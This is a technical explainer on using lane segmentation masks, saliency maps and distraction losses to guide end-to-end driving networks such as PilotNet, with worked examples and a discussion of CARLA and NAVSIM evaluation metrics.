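# Lane Segmentation and Other Interpretable Outputs as Training Guidance for End-to-End Driving Networks

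## What is an end-to-end driving network, and what can a readable output add to it?

An end-to-end driving network is a single trained network that maps sensor input, usually camera images, to control commands such as steering, or to a planned path for the car. The older design divides driving among separate modules. Perception finds lanes and other vehicles, prediction estimates where those vehicles will go, planning chooses a path, and control converts that path into steering and pedal movements.

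Suppose a car is in the left lane of a road that bends to the left, with a lorry alongside in the right lane. In a modular car, perception outputs two curved lane lines and a box labelled "lorry", prediction estimates how the box will move round the bend, planning produces a path between the lines, and control turns the wheel. If the car drifts towards the lorry, an engineer can check each output in turn to find the faulty one. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call this the main advantage of the modular design.

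A modular driving system loses information between modules. For example, a box labelled "lorry" omits the flashing indicator that warns of a lane change. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with good planning. End-to-end driving removes these hand-designed interfaces. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes the whole chain as one learning task in which the model should find its own intermediate representations.

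End-to-end driving dates back to at least 1989, when ALVINN, a network with 29 hidden units, steered a vehicle using a laser range finder and a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels (Kapse, 2026, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*). In 2016, NVIDIA's PilotNet steered a car on real roads with a much larger convolutional network, and its engineers later used saliency maps to look for the image regions that influenced its steering. Many current networks contain recognisable structure, such as lane vectors or grids of occupied space. Guan and colleagues still count them as end-to-end because training couples every part to the final driving output. When that output is a future path for the car, the network, or the part that produces the path, is called a planner.

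### Learning from a steering angle

Most of these networks learn by imitation. One training example is a camera frame of the bend together with the steering angle that the human driver chose at that instant. On a scale where −1 is full left and +1 full right, the recorded angle might be −0.20. The untrained network outputs −0.05, so its error is 0.15. The training procedure computes how each of the network's internal weights contributed to that error and shifts all of them slightly to reduce it, then moves to the next frame. Written out, training searches for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over the recorded pairs of observation *o* and action *a*:

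$$\pi_\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)}\left[\mathcal{L}(\pi_\theta(o),\, a)\right]$$

The example gives the number −0.20 but doesn't indicate that the lane line is the reason for the turn, or that the lorry, the trees and the sky are irrelevant to it.

This is why researchers call the network a black box. Anyone with access can print out every weight, but no weight stands for "lane", and the network has no intermediate output that would show where an error began. In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that the activation maps of CIL++, a camera-only driving network, were far from readable even when the network drove perfectly.

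Without the reason for an action, a network can also learn the wrong one. Lorries in the recordings mostly keep to their lane, so the side of a lorry follows much the same curve in the image as the lane marking. A network that steers parallel to the lorry therefore fits those recordings about as well as one that follows the marking, and the difference shows only when the lorry drifts. *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses the term "causal confusion" for such a failure to separate spurious correlations from true factors. A network can also learn shortcuts that don't involve the image. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recall an earlier result in which a simple network, given only the car's own speed and acceleration, matched the best published scores on nuScenes, a standard set of driving recordings.

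### Masks, auxiliary outputs and maps of attention

Lane segmentation labels each pixel of an image as lane marking or not. The result is a mask, a grid the size of the image with ones on the pixels of the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. For the bend, the mask shows two thin curved stripes on an empty background, and a person can tell at a glance whether they are in the right place. A mask can also cover other classes. Porres and colleagues included vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs and road borders, and left out anything beyond a set distance from the car.

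When a network must produce such a mask in addition to its driving output, the mask is an auxiliary output. Depth estimates and boxes around other vehicles can also be auxiliary outputs.

Masks for training often come from a source that the car will not have on the road, such as a simulator that records which pixels are paint or a human annotator who traces the lines. Data that is available in training but not when the network drives is called privileged information. It can mislead the network being trained. One common scheme first trains a teacher network on the simulator's true state of the world and then trains a camera-based student to copy it. If the teacher brakes for a motorcyclist hidden behind a lorry, the student receives an example of braking with no visible cause. Guan and colleagues warn that, because of this mismatch, an expert with perfect knowledge can be a poor teacher for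 a network with limited sensors.

Two kinds of picture are meant to show which parts of an image a network's output comes from, and they are easily confused. One shows the attention weights inside a transformer, a type of network that treats an image as a sequence of patches. For every patch, each layer of the transformer computes a set of positive weights that sum to one and determine how much each patch contributes to the next layer. If the lane marking has a weight of 0.30 and the lorry has a weight of 0.03, the marking counts ten times as much.

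A saliency map is a picture of the pixels credited with the output, which an analyst computes from the network's activations or gradients. A gradient method, for instance, estimates how much the steering angle would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Saliency maps therefore work for networks without attention layers, such as PilotNet. Attention weights are used to compute the steering angle, so changing them can change the angle, whereas deleting a saliency map doesn't affect the driving. Neither attention weights nor saliency maps are guaranteed to be faithful, that is, to show what the output depends on.

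### Four ways to connect a mask to the driving

An engineer who has a lane mask can feed it to the driving network as input, train the network to predict it, penalise attention that falls outside it, or compare it with the driving output at run time.

The most direct method is to feed the mask into the driving network. The mask can be added as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, or multiplied with the image so that the painted lines stay and other objects, such as a lorry, fade. But the car then needs a mask for every frame, which means running a segmentation network on board. If a shadow breaks the line in the predicted mask, the driving network receives the broken line. And if the mask is a separate channel, training may not lead the network to use it.

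When the network predicts the mask, shared layers process the image, one branch outputs the steering angle and another outputs the mask. The training loss adds the two errors together. The extra work is limited to training, because the engineer can remove the mask branch before the car drives. A frame of 300 by 300 pixels, the size that Porres and colleagues used, supplies 90,000 mask labels, whereas imitation alone supplies only a steering angle and an acceleration. For this reason, Guan and colleagues credit auxiliary tasks with denser gradients, and they consider such tasks one of the main reasons modern systems work. However, an accurate mask proves only that the shared layers contain lane information, and the steering branch may ignore that information and still follow the lorry.

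Attention guidance addresses that weak point by penalising the network for where its attention weights or saliency map fall. Robinet's *Minimizing Supervision for Vision-Based Perception and Control in Autonomous Driving* used pixel-relevance heatmaps, a form of saliency map, to force a steering network to focus on lane markings. A distraction loss is a penalty equal to the share of the saliency map outside the markings, so if 40 per cent of the map lies on the lorry and the rest on the paint, the loss is 0.4. Porres and colleagues instead used an attention loss, which penalises the difference between a transformer's attention weights and the mask. Both methods need the mask only in training and leave the network's architecture unchanged. The choice of mask matters because a lane-only mask makes attention to the lorry count as an error, even though a driver in that bend has good reason to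 watch it.

The run-time comparison needs no change to how the network learns to drive. A monitor compares the lane segmentation with the driving output and raises an alarm when they conflict, for example when the lane lines bend left but the steering stays straight. A planned path suits this better than a steering angle because software can check directly whether the path crosses the lane lines. Guan and colleagues expect that keeping readable outputs in the deployed system will help with debugging and safety monitoring but may add delay and require extra calibration. However, if the mask and the path come from the same shared layers, one error in processing the image can corrupt both in the same way, and the monitor will not detect a conflict.

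Mirzaie and Rosenhahn give a wider classification, with five families of interpretability methods for driving: attention, semantic inputs, auxiliary tasks, maps of the estimated cost of each possible path, and natural-language explanations. The first three overlap with attention guidance, mask input and mask prediction.

### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Open-loop evaluation feeds recorded frames to the network and compares each prediction with what the human driver did. Closed-loop evaluation lets the network drive, normally in a simulator, so its errors affect the frames it sees next. If the planner aims 20 centimetres too far right throughout the bend, its open-loop error is 20 centimetres on every frame, because each frame was recorded from the human driver's position. In closed loop, the next frame comes from a position nearer the lorry. Human drivers rarely get into that position,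 so the training data hardly covers it, and the next prediction is likely to be worse.

The two kinds of test can rank networks differently. Wang and colleagues compared average distance from the recorded path with closed-loop driving score for seven published methods and found no significant correlation (Spearman's ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43). UniAD, a planner from 2023, had the smallest open-loop error of the seven but the second-lowest driving score. Seven methods is a small sample, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier work with the same result.

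Much of this research uses the open-source simulator CARLA, which has four usual measures. Success rate is the percentage of routes on which the car reaches its destination. Route completion is the percentage of a route that the car covers. The infraction score starts at 1.0 and falls with each collision or traffic offence, so higher is better. The driving score is route completion multiplied by the infraction score for each route, averaged over all routes.

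Benchmarks define success differently. Porres and colleagues count a test drive as successful if the car reaches its destination, while Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, also requires that it commit no infractions. The formula for the infraction score has changed too. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each infraction multiplies the score by a coefficient below one. In *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the score is 1 / (1 + the sum of the coefficients).

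| Infraction | Version 1.0: multiply by | Version 2.1: add to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

A car that scrapes the lorry once and completes 80 per cent of its route scores 80 × 0.60 = 48 under the old rule and 80 / 1.70 = 47 under the new one. The scores differ more when a car commits many infractions. If a car hits a vehicle in every tenth of the route, its score under the old rule peaks at 7.2 after two tenths and falls to 0.6 by the end, so it gains by stopping early. Its score under the new rule rises from 8.3 after two tenths to 12.5 at the end. CARLA adopted the new rule in March 2025 because participants had learnt to stop early, and it advises against comparing scores from version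 2.1 with those from 2.0.

### EPDMS

Many recent planners report results on NAVSIM v2, a benchmark that uses real recordings. The planner outputs a path for the next four seconds, a simple vehicle model follows it, and a set of rules scores the outcome. The score, EPDMS (Extended Predictive Driver Model Score), runs from 0 to 100. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a product of penalties and a weighted average:

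$$\text{EPDMS} = 100 \cdot NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,TTC + 5\,EP + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}$$

The four factors in front cover at-fault collisions (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), driving in the legal direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). A zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. The average covers time to collision (TTC), progress (EP), lane keeping (LK) and two comfort terms (HC and EC). A planner gets either full credit or none for lane keeping. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that it loses the credit if it drives too far from the centre line for an extended time, and that the rule does not apply at intersections. A filter waives a violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene, such as crossing a line to get round an obstacle.

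Suppose the planner takes the bend without touching the lorry, makes 0.8 of the possible progress, and stays close to the right-hand marking long enough to score zero for lane keeping. Its weighted average is (5 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16, or a score of 81. Poor lane keeping alone can lower the score by at most 12.5 points, whereas leaving the drivable area reduces it to zero. A method that improves lane position may therefore change EPDMS very little.

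The full version adds a second stage that tests recovery. Before the evaluation, Cao and colleagues render artificial camera views from positions up to two metres to either side of the human's path. The planner also drives from these views, and those closest to where its first-stage path ended count most. The benchmark then multiplies the two stages' scores. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained about 80 per cent of the variance in closed-loop results, compared with 70 per cent for the best single-stage test. That comparison left out lane keeping, traffic lights and one comfort term because the closed-loop simulator did not support them. It also used planners with access to true object positions and maps. The result is therefore good evidence for the general design, but little evidence about the lane-keeping term or planners that drive from cameras.

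Wang and colleagues tested the older five-term version of the score on eight published planners and found that it correlated closely with the CARLA driving score (ρ = 0.90). One exception was SafeDrive, a cautious planner with the best collision and drivable-area results of the eight, which ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in CARLA. They attributed the drop to CARLA's penalties for slow driving.

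EPDMS figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) notes that the common "navtest" split uses only the first stage, while the harder "navhard" split multiplies the scores from both stages, which usually gives much lower numbers. *DriveFuture* (2026) also marks with an asterisk the scores calculated before a correction to the human-behaviour filter.

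## Do steering networks find the lane markings on their own?

Attention guidance is worth adding only if an unguided network relies on the wrong parts of the image. PilotNet is a good test case because NVIDIA trained it without lane labels and then spent years examining what it had learnt.

### Training on steering alone

The original PilotNet has nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. The first layer normalises the image. The next five are convolutional. Each slides small filters across its input to produce feature maps, which are grids of numbers that are high wherever a filter's pattern occurs. The first three convolutional layers use 5 by 5 pixel filters and move them two pixels at a time, so each layer roughly halves the width and height of the grid. The last two use 3 by 3 filters and move them one pixel at a time. Three fully connected layers then reduce the result to a single number,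 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. On a straight road r is infinite, so 1/r is zero.

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a steering network to output 1/r, the inverse of the car's turning radius, by minimising the squared difference between its output and the human driver's value. They collected about 72 hours of driving, kept only the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and included a higher proportion of curves. They also warped camera images to imitate a car that had drifted or turned away from its lane, and labelled each warped image with the steering that would bring the car back in two seconds.

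The warped images probably matter a great deal, because two of them can show the same road, trees and lorry but need different steering. The network therefore has to infer the car's position in its lane from the image, even though no label marks the lane.

On a typical drive from NVIDIA's office in New Jersey, PilotNet steered about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Bojarski and colleagues also looked at the feature maps of its first two layers. For a picture of an unpaved road, the maps traced the road's outline, and for a picture of a forest they contained mostly noise. This is evidence that the network detected the road's outline, but weaker evidence that it used the outline to steer, since early layers pass on many details that later layers ignore.

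### How VisualBackProp works

Deep layers respond more selectively than early ones, but their feature maps are small and coarse. Early layers have detailed maps full of irrelevant edges. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, combined the two into a saliency map, as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and keep every convolutional layer's feature maps, in which negative values have become zero.
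2. Average the maps within each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
3. Scale the deepest grid up to the size of the grid before it, by spreading each value over the patch that the filter covered.
4. Multiply the two grids cell by cell.
5. Scale the product up and multiply again, layer by layer, until it is as large as the input image. Then rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a network with two convolutional layers processes the bend with the lorry. Its deepest layer has two feature maps, and their average is:

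$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\4&2\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The layer before it has a 4 by 4 average, in which the 2s lie on the lane marking and the 4s on the side of the lorry. If each deep value came from a separate 2 by 2 patch, scaling up copies it into four cells. The multiplication is then:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3&0&0\\3&3&0&0\\3&3&1&1\\3&3&1&1\end{pmatrix}\odot\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0&4\\0&2&0&4\\2&0&0&4\\2&0&0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&6&0&0\\0&6&0&0\\6&0&0&4\\6&0&0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

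If this grid is already as large as the image, only the rescaling remains. Dividing by 6 gives the lane marking a value of 1.0, the lower half of the lorry 0.67 and the upper half zero. The lorry had twice the marking's activation in the early layer but hardly any in the deep layer. In PilotNet the 5 by 5 patches overlap, so the spread-out values add up there and the map is more blurred than in this example.

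For a pixel X with value γ(X), the method amounts to the formula

$$\phi(X) = c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P} a_e$$

where c is a constant, P runs over every path from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, and the a's are the activations along that path. A pixel scores highly if many strongly active paths lead from it. The learned weights do not appear, though Bojarski and colleagues argue that for small filters the result is still a good approximation of each pixel's contribution. The paths also end before the fully connected layers that compute the steering, so the map cannot by itself establish what the steering depends on.

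The method took 2.0 milliseconds per image, which was fast enough to run in a moving car. Layer-wise relevance propagation, an established method that traces the output back through the network, gave very similar pictures but took 24.6 milliseconds.

### What the maps highlighted

The VisualBackProp experiments used two other steering networks, each with ten convolutional layers. Bojarski and colleagues trained them on 190,000 grey-scale frames from a Udacity driving dataset, with the steering-wheel angle as the only label. The maps were diffuse early in training. By the end, after 32 passes through the data, they followed the lane markings and left out painted lines that ran across the road, which are of little use for steering.

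The exceptions are more informative for training guidance. Where shadows fell across the road, the map highlighted the lane markings only between the shadows. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left-hand marking disappeared and the highlighted area moved to the right-hand one. The steering error changed by almost six degrees, from −2.65 to +3.21. On one sharp turn, the map highlighted a poor cue and the error reached 20.74 degrees.

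In another group of images, one of the networks highlighted other cars but not the lane markings. Its errors there ranged from 0.72 to 7.72 degrees. The smallest error would look like good driving, just as steering parallel to the lorry does while the lorry stays in its lane.

Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) applied the method to PilotNet itself in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*. On a marked road, the map highlighted solid and dashed lane lines and the bases of cars, but not a pedestrian crossing line. On a street without markings it highlighted the parked cars, and on another road it highlighted the grass at the edge. A human driver would use much the same cues, but a distraction loss with a lane-only mask would penalise attention to all of them except the lane lines.

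However, these pictures are hand-picked. Neither study counted how often the map fell on the lane, so the claim can't be much more precise than "often".

Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, give a further reason for caution, since their most accurate model did not have the clearest saliency map. They trained PilotNet's architecture on Udacity data and drew saliency maps from gradients. With light changes to the training images, the map highlighted the lane markings and the root-mean-square error on the validation set was 0.09. With heavy changes, such as large rotations and artificial shadows, almost nothing stood out and the error rose to 0.19, not far below the 0.21 that comes from always predicting zero. Their most accurate model, a large pre-trained image network called ResNet50, had an error of 0.071 on the test set,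 against 0.099 for PilotNet's architecture, but its map was covered in regularly spaced blotches. Du and colleagues suspected that the blotches were artefacts of the pre-trained network.

### Moving the highlighted pixels

Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the highlighted regions controlled the steering by altering the images and measuring the effect. They selected every pixel above a threshold in the saliency map and widened the selection by 30 pixels, because units in deep layers respond to areas much larger than a single pixel. They treated the rest of the image as background, then made three kinds of test image by shifting the salient regions, the background, or the whole picture sideways.

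If the salient regions control the steering, shifting them alone should change PilotNet's output, 1/r, about as much as shifting the whole image, and shifting only the background should change it very little. In a test of 200 images with a range of shifts to the left and right, the median change in 1/r was proportional to the shift when only the salient regions moved, and nearly as large as when the whole image moved. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

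This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because it measures how the steering responds to a change in the input. The seams left by cutting out and moving part of an image were absent from PilotNet's training images, but they are unlikely to explain the response, because shifting the background also leaves seams and barely changed the steering.

The size of the selected area is a more serious problem. Early versions of PilotNet took in an image of 209 by 65 pixels. If the selection was made at that resolution, a margin of 30 pixels is nearly half the height of the image, and it turns a thin lane line into a broad band that includes much plain road. The study did not include a comparison with an equally large area chosen at random. The selection also contained everything the map had highlighted, including cars and kerbs as well as paint. The experiment therefore supports the claim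 that PilotNet steered by the regions in its saliency maps, taken together, but it does not isolate the effect of the lane markings. A median over 200 images can also hide frames in which the network relied on something else.

### When PilotNet followed something else

NVIDIA had two such failures. The first was in 2017 at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, where PilotNet was to drive on a closed course. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) recall in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that the team set up the course in rainy weather and tuned the car with recordings made there. The car drove less well once the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the fencing and banners around the course also changed. The network had presumably learnt to rely partly on the surroundings. Retraining with new recordings that had different lighting and different objects at the edge of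 the course fixed both problems.

The second failure was harder to see. NVIDIA tested new versions in a simulator built from real recordings. When the simulated car left the human driver's path, the simulator warped the recorded image to show the view from the new position. The warping assumed flat ground, so it distorted anything that stood above the road, such as a lamp post. In 2016 the team had judged that such distortions were not a major problem for training. In mid-2019, simulator scores kept rising while driving on real roads became less stable.

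Networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator whenever the human in the recording had changed lanes. This was the clue that they were following the distortion caused by image warping. An undistorted image meant that the car was on the human's path, and a distorted one showed how far it had strayed. Because the training images were warped in the same way and the human's path was the target, the distortion predicted the correct steering very well. Bojarski and colleagues found the same behaviour even on synthetic images of flat ground, where the remaining traces of distortion were too subtle for people to see.

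To measure the effect, they recorded the same motorway twice, with the driver keeping close to the left edge of the lane and then close to the right. A network that follows the road should end up in the same place in both simulations. Their score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{y_L-\bar{y}}{y_{HL}}+\frac{y_R-\bar{y}}{y_{HR}}\right|\times 100\%$$

where $y_L$ and $y_R$ are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the two simulations, $\bar{y}$ is the mean of those two, and $y_{HL}$ and $y_{HR}$ are the human's distances. If the human drove one metre to either side and the network half a metre to either side, the score is 50 per cent. Networks trained on human paths often scored above that.

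The remedy was to train the network to predict the line midway between lane edges marked by human labellers. Since drivers wander within a lane, the distortion no longer matched the correct answer, and the scores fell below 5 per cent. By 2020 PilotNet also predicted lane boundaries. The network had become famous for finding lanes without lane labels, but it now used them in its targets and outputs, though not in a penalty on its saliency map.

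### From right-hand to left-hand traffic

Driving in another country also tests what a steering network has learnt. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues, 2025) tested PilotNet and a ResNet trained on American roads, where traffic keeps right, on highways in Queensland, where it keeps left. It compared four kinds of training: American images, mirrored American images, and each of these followed by fine-tuning on Australian recordings. The Australian dataset had 30,000 frames, selected from about five hours of driving to include varied steering.

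The saliency maps were made with Integrated Gradients, which adds up each pixel's gradient as the image fades in from a blank one. An edge detector located the lane lines, which divided the road area into a left part, a centre part between the lines and a right part. The shares below are averages over a random subset of test images. The slope comes from a line fitted to predicted against actual steering angles, so a perfect network would have a slope of 1.

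| Network and training | Left (%) | Centre (%) | Right (%) | Mean squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PilotNet, American | 25.3 | 42.2 | 32.5 | 343.59 | −0.18 |
| PilotNet, mirrored | 74.97 | 21 | 4.42 | 930.03 | −0.47 |
| PilotNet, American then Australian | 41.16 | 48.46 | 10.3 | 4.17 | 0.22 |
| PilotNet, mirrored then Australian | 53.35 | 27 | 19.2 | 3.51 | 0.44 |
| ResNet, American | 16.14 | 32.08 | 51.77 | 359.57 | 0.12 |
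| ResNet, mirrored | 64.92 | 15.9 | 19.17 | 824.27 | −0.55 |
| ResNet, American then Australian | 43.95 | 27.1 | 28.93 | 4.18 | 0.52 |
| ResNet, mirrored then Australian | 52.19 | 27.94 | 19.85 | 3.88 | 0.55 |

Fine-tuning moved the saliency of both American networks to the left and greatly reduced their errors. Mirrored pre-training lowered the final error by a further 16 per cent for PilotNet and 7 per cent for the ResNet. Mehraban and colleagues conclude that this pre-training gives the network a useful starting point for left-hand roads.

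The two mirrored networks without fine-tuning had the largest left-hand shares in the study but steered the worst. PilotNet, one of the two, had an error of 930, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 30 degrees. A large left-hand share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a network has adapted well.

Mehraban and colleagues blame the worse steering on mirrored signs and other reversed details. A simpler explanation may be that the steering angles were not mirrored along with the images. A mirrored bend needs the opposite steering angle, so a label of −0.20 has to become +0.20, but the study describes flipping the images and does not mention the angles. Unchanged labels would have taught the network to steer the wrong way, which would fit the negative slopes. This is a guess, but it would also explain how saliency could move to the expected side of the road while the steering got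 worse.

The study's other limits make the shares hard to use as a measure of lane-finding. The left part runs from the lane line to the edge of the road area, so a high share can come from the verge. The shares are not adjusted for the size of each part, and the study does not report how many images they are based on. All the recordings come from highways, and none of the networks drove in closed loop. The study reports only one result for each kind of training, so a gap as small as that between 4.18 and 3.88 could be chance.

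### Where guidance could still help

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) examined two current planners, GTRS and iPad, with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as a small number of separately active features. They found a group of features for intersections and lane markings, and one in GTRS that responded to yellow road markings at left turns. But GTRS learns to predict scores that include lane keeping, and iPad has a mapping task, so these features don't show that a network would find the lane if it were trained on steering alone.

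The older networks often did. On a clear road with visible paint, a penalty for highlighting the wrong pixels would have corrected little. Guidance could help more with shadows, heavy traffic, changing surroundings and cues that exist only in the training data.

Even in those cases, other fixes can work. NVIDIA dealt with the banners by collecting more recordings and with the distortions by changing the target, and the Australian networks improved with 30,000 local frames. Guidance is also limited by what the camera records. In two examples from *Mask What Matters* (2026), a study of video pre-training for driving, the predicted path ended 0.71 metres from the true one where the lane markings were clear and 7.36 metres away where they were washed out. A mask can teach a network to detect faint paint or use the edge of the road, but it cannot add contrast that is missing from the image.

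Steering error averaged over all frames is a poor measure of whether guidance helps, since the unguided network already handles most frames. A better comparison would report the error only on frames where the unguided network's saliency misses the lane.

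## How does a lane mask become a penalty on where a steering network looks?

A lane mask that exists only for the training recordings is privileged information. The method for turning it into a penalty on a steering network comes from a general theory of learning with such information, which was adapted to image classification and then to steering.

### Learning from a teacher's explanations

Vladimir Vapnik introduced the idea of privileged information in 2006. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) adds it to the usual training pair of an input x and its correct answer y. Each training example becomes a triplet (x, x\*, y), where x\* is the privileged information, supplied by a teacher.

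One of their examples is a classifier for biopsy images. The image is x, the diagnosis is y, and the pathologist's written report is x\*. Reports exist for past cases, but a surgeon who needs an answer during an operation can't wait for one. In lane following, x is the camera frame, y is the steering angle and x\* is the lane mask.

Vapnik and Izmailov base their expectation of faster learning on support vector machines, which classify examples by finding the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The theoretical limit on the machine's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, if a boundary can separate them without error, but only in proportion to 1/√n otherwise. They illustrate the difference by comparing 320 examples in the first case with 100,000 in the second, since the square root of 100,000 is about 316.

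They suspect that the gap comes from the number of unknowns. When the classes overlap, the machine must estimate the boundary and also a "slack" for each example, which measures how far that example falls short of the margin, so it always has more unknowns than examples. A teacher who supplied the slacks would restore the fast rate. No real teacher knows them, so the machine estimates them from x\*, and the gain depends on how well x\* predicts them.

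*Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) still cites the faster rate, but only "under certain conditions". Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* that the proof of this rate covers only support vector machines with a particular family of decision rules. A steering network is a convolutional network that predicts an angle, so the figure of 320 examples can't be used to predict how much data a lane mask would save.

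*Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) applied the idea to object recognition, with bounding boxes, attributes and text as the extra information. It assumed that images that are easy or hard to classify from the extra information are also easy or hard to classify from their pixels. A mask can be used more directly, because it marks positions in the image.

### Comparing a heatmap with a mask

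Bisla and Choromanska (2018), in *VisualBackProp for learning using privileged information with CNNs*, used this property to train image classifiers. VisualBackProp, the saliency method that NVIDIA applied to PilotNet, only averages, enlarges and multiplies feature maps. Training can therefore pass a gradient back through all of its steps. Bisla and Choromanska computed the heatmap H during training, compared it with the object's mask M, and added the difference to the classification loss. They tried two versions:

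$$\text{full focus} = \lVert H - M \rVert_1 \qquad\qquad \text{half focus} = \lVert H - H \odot M \rVert_1$$

Here ⊙ multiplies two grids cell by cell, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of all the cells. Half focus penalises only heat outside the mask, while full focus also penalises missing heat inside it.

They trained ResNet50 on two collections of everyday photographs and one of skin lesions. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain an object above images that don't. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random melanoma above a random lesion of another kind.

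| Test | No mask | Full focus | Half focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, mean average precision | 0.858 | 0.863 | 0.882 |
| ImageNet detection, mean average precision | 0.260 | 0.248 | 0.287 |
| Skin lesions, AUC for melanoma | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.807 |

On PASCAL VOC, half focus improved results on all 20 classes, while full focus improved ten and made ten worse. The ImageNet images had no masks, so Bisla and Choromanska used bounding boxes. A box around a bird includes a lot of sky, and full focus penalises the network for ignoring that sky, while half focus does not. The difference matters for lane following too, because masks from a segmentation network are often imprecise.

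The skin-lesion images contained hairs and rulers that a network could learn to rely on. Bisla and Choromanska also tried feeding the mask in as a fourth input channel, which lowered the AUC to 0.729, and cutting out the background, which lowered it to 0.726. They do not explain either drop.

The melanoma gains from full and half focus are too small to be convincing. The test set had 117 melanomas among 600 lesions, so the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.026 for an AUC near 0.80, which is twice the larger of the two gains. Bisla and Choromanska also report only one result per method. The improvement across all 20 PASCAL VOC classes is better evidence, and it favours half focus.

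### The distraction loss

Robinet, Demeules and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Privileged Information to Limit Distraction in End-to-End Lane Following*, applied the method to steering, and Robinet describes it more fully in his 2022 thesis. Written out for a heatmap H and a lane mask M, the distraction loss is:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\lVert H \odot M \rVert_1}{\lVert H \rVert_1}$$

For the bend with the lorry, the rescaled heatmap from the earlier VisualBackProp example and the lane mask are:

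$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0.67\\1&0&0&0.67\end{pmatrix}\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The heat on the marking adds up to 4 and the heat on the lorry to 1.33, so D = 1 − 4/5.33 = 0.25. Other heatmaps for the same frame show how D differs from the two earlier penalties:

| Bright cells in the heatmap | Full focus | Half focus | D |
|---|---|---|---|
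| Whole marking, and lower half of the lorry at 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| Whole marking only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One cell of the marking only | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower half of the lorry only, at 1.0 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

D is half focus divided by the total heat. The lane-following experiment used images of 66 by 200 pixels, so half focus could in principle reach 13,200, whereas D always lies between 0 and 1. Frames with a lot of heat therefore don't dominate the training.

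The full training loss adds D to the squared steering error, where ŷ is the predicted angle and y is the human driver's:

$$L = (\hat{y}-y)^2 + \lambda D$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 removes it. If the network predicts −0.05 in the bend where the human steered −0.20, the squared error is 0.0225. With λ = 5, the penalty is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, more than fifty times as large. This ratio depends on the steering angle's unit. Changing from degrees to radians divides the squared error by about 3,300 but leaves D the same, so a λ that works on one dataset can't simply be copied to another.

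### The gradient through both branches

PilotNet's convolutional layers feed both the steering output and the heatmap, so for a weight w in one of them the gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 2(\hat{y}-y)\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial w} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial w}$$

The steering part pushes the prediction from −0.05 towards −0.20. It flows back through the fully connected layers, then the convolutional ones, and strengthens any feature that would have helped, including the side of the lorry if that follows the bend.

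The distraction part begins at the heatmap. For each cell, the derivative of D is

$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial H_i} = \begin{cases} -D/\lVert H\rVert_1 & \text{on the marking}\\ (1-D)/\lVert H\rVert_1 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it brightens the marking and dims the rest. When D is 0.25, the gradient that dims a lorry cell is three times as large as the one that brightens a marking cell.

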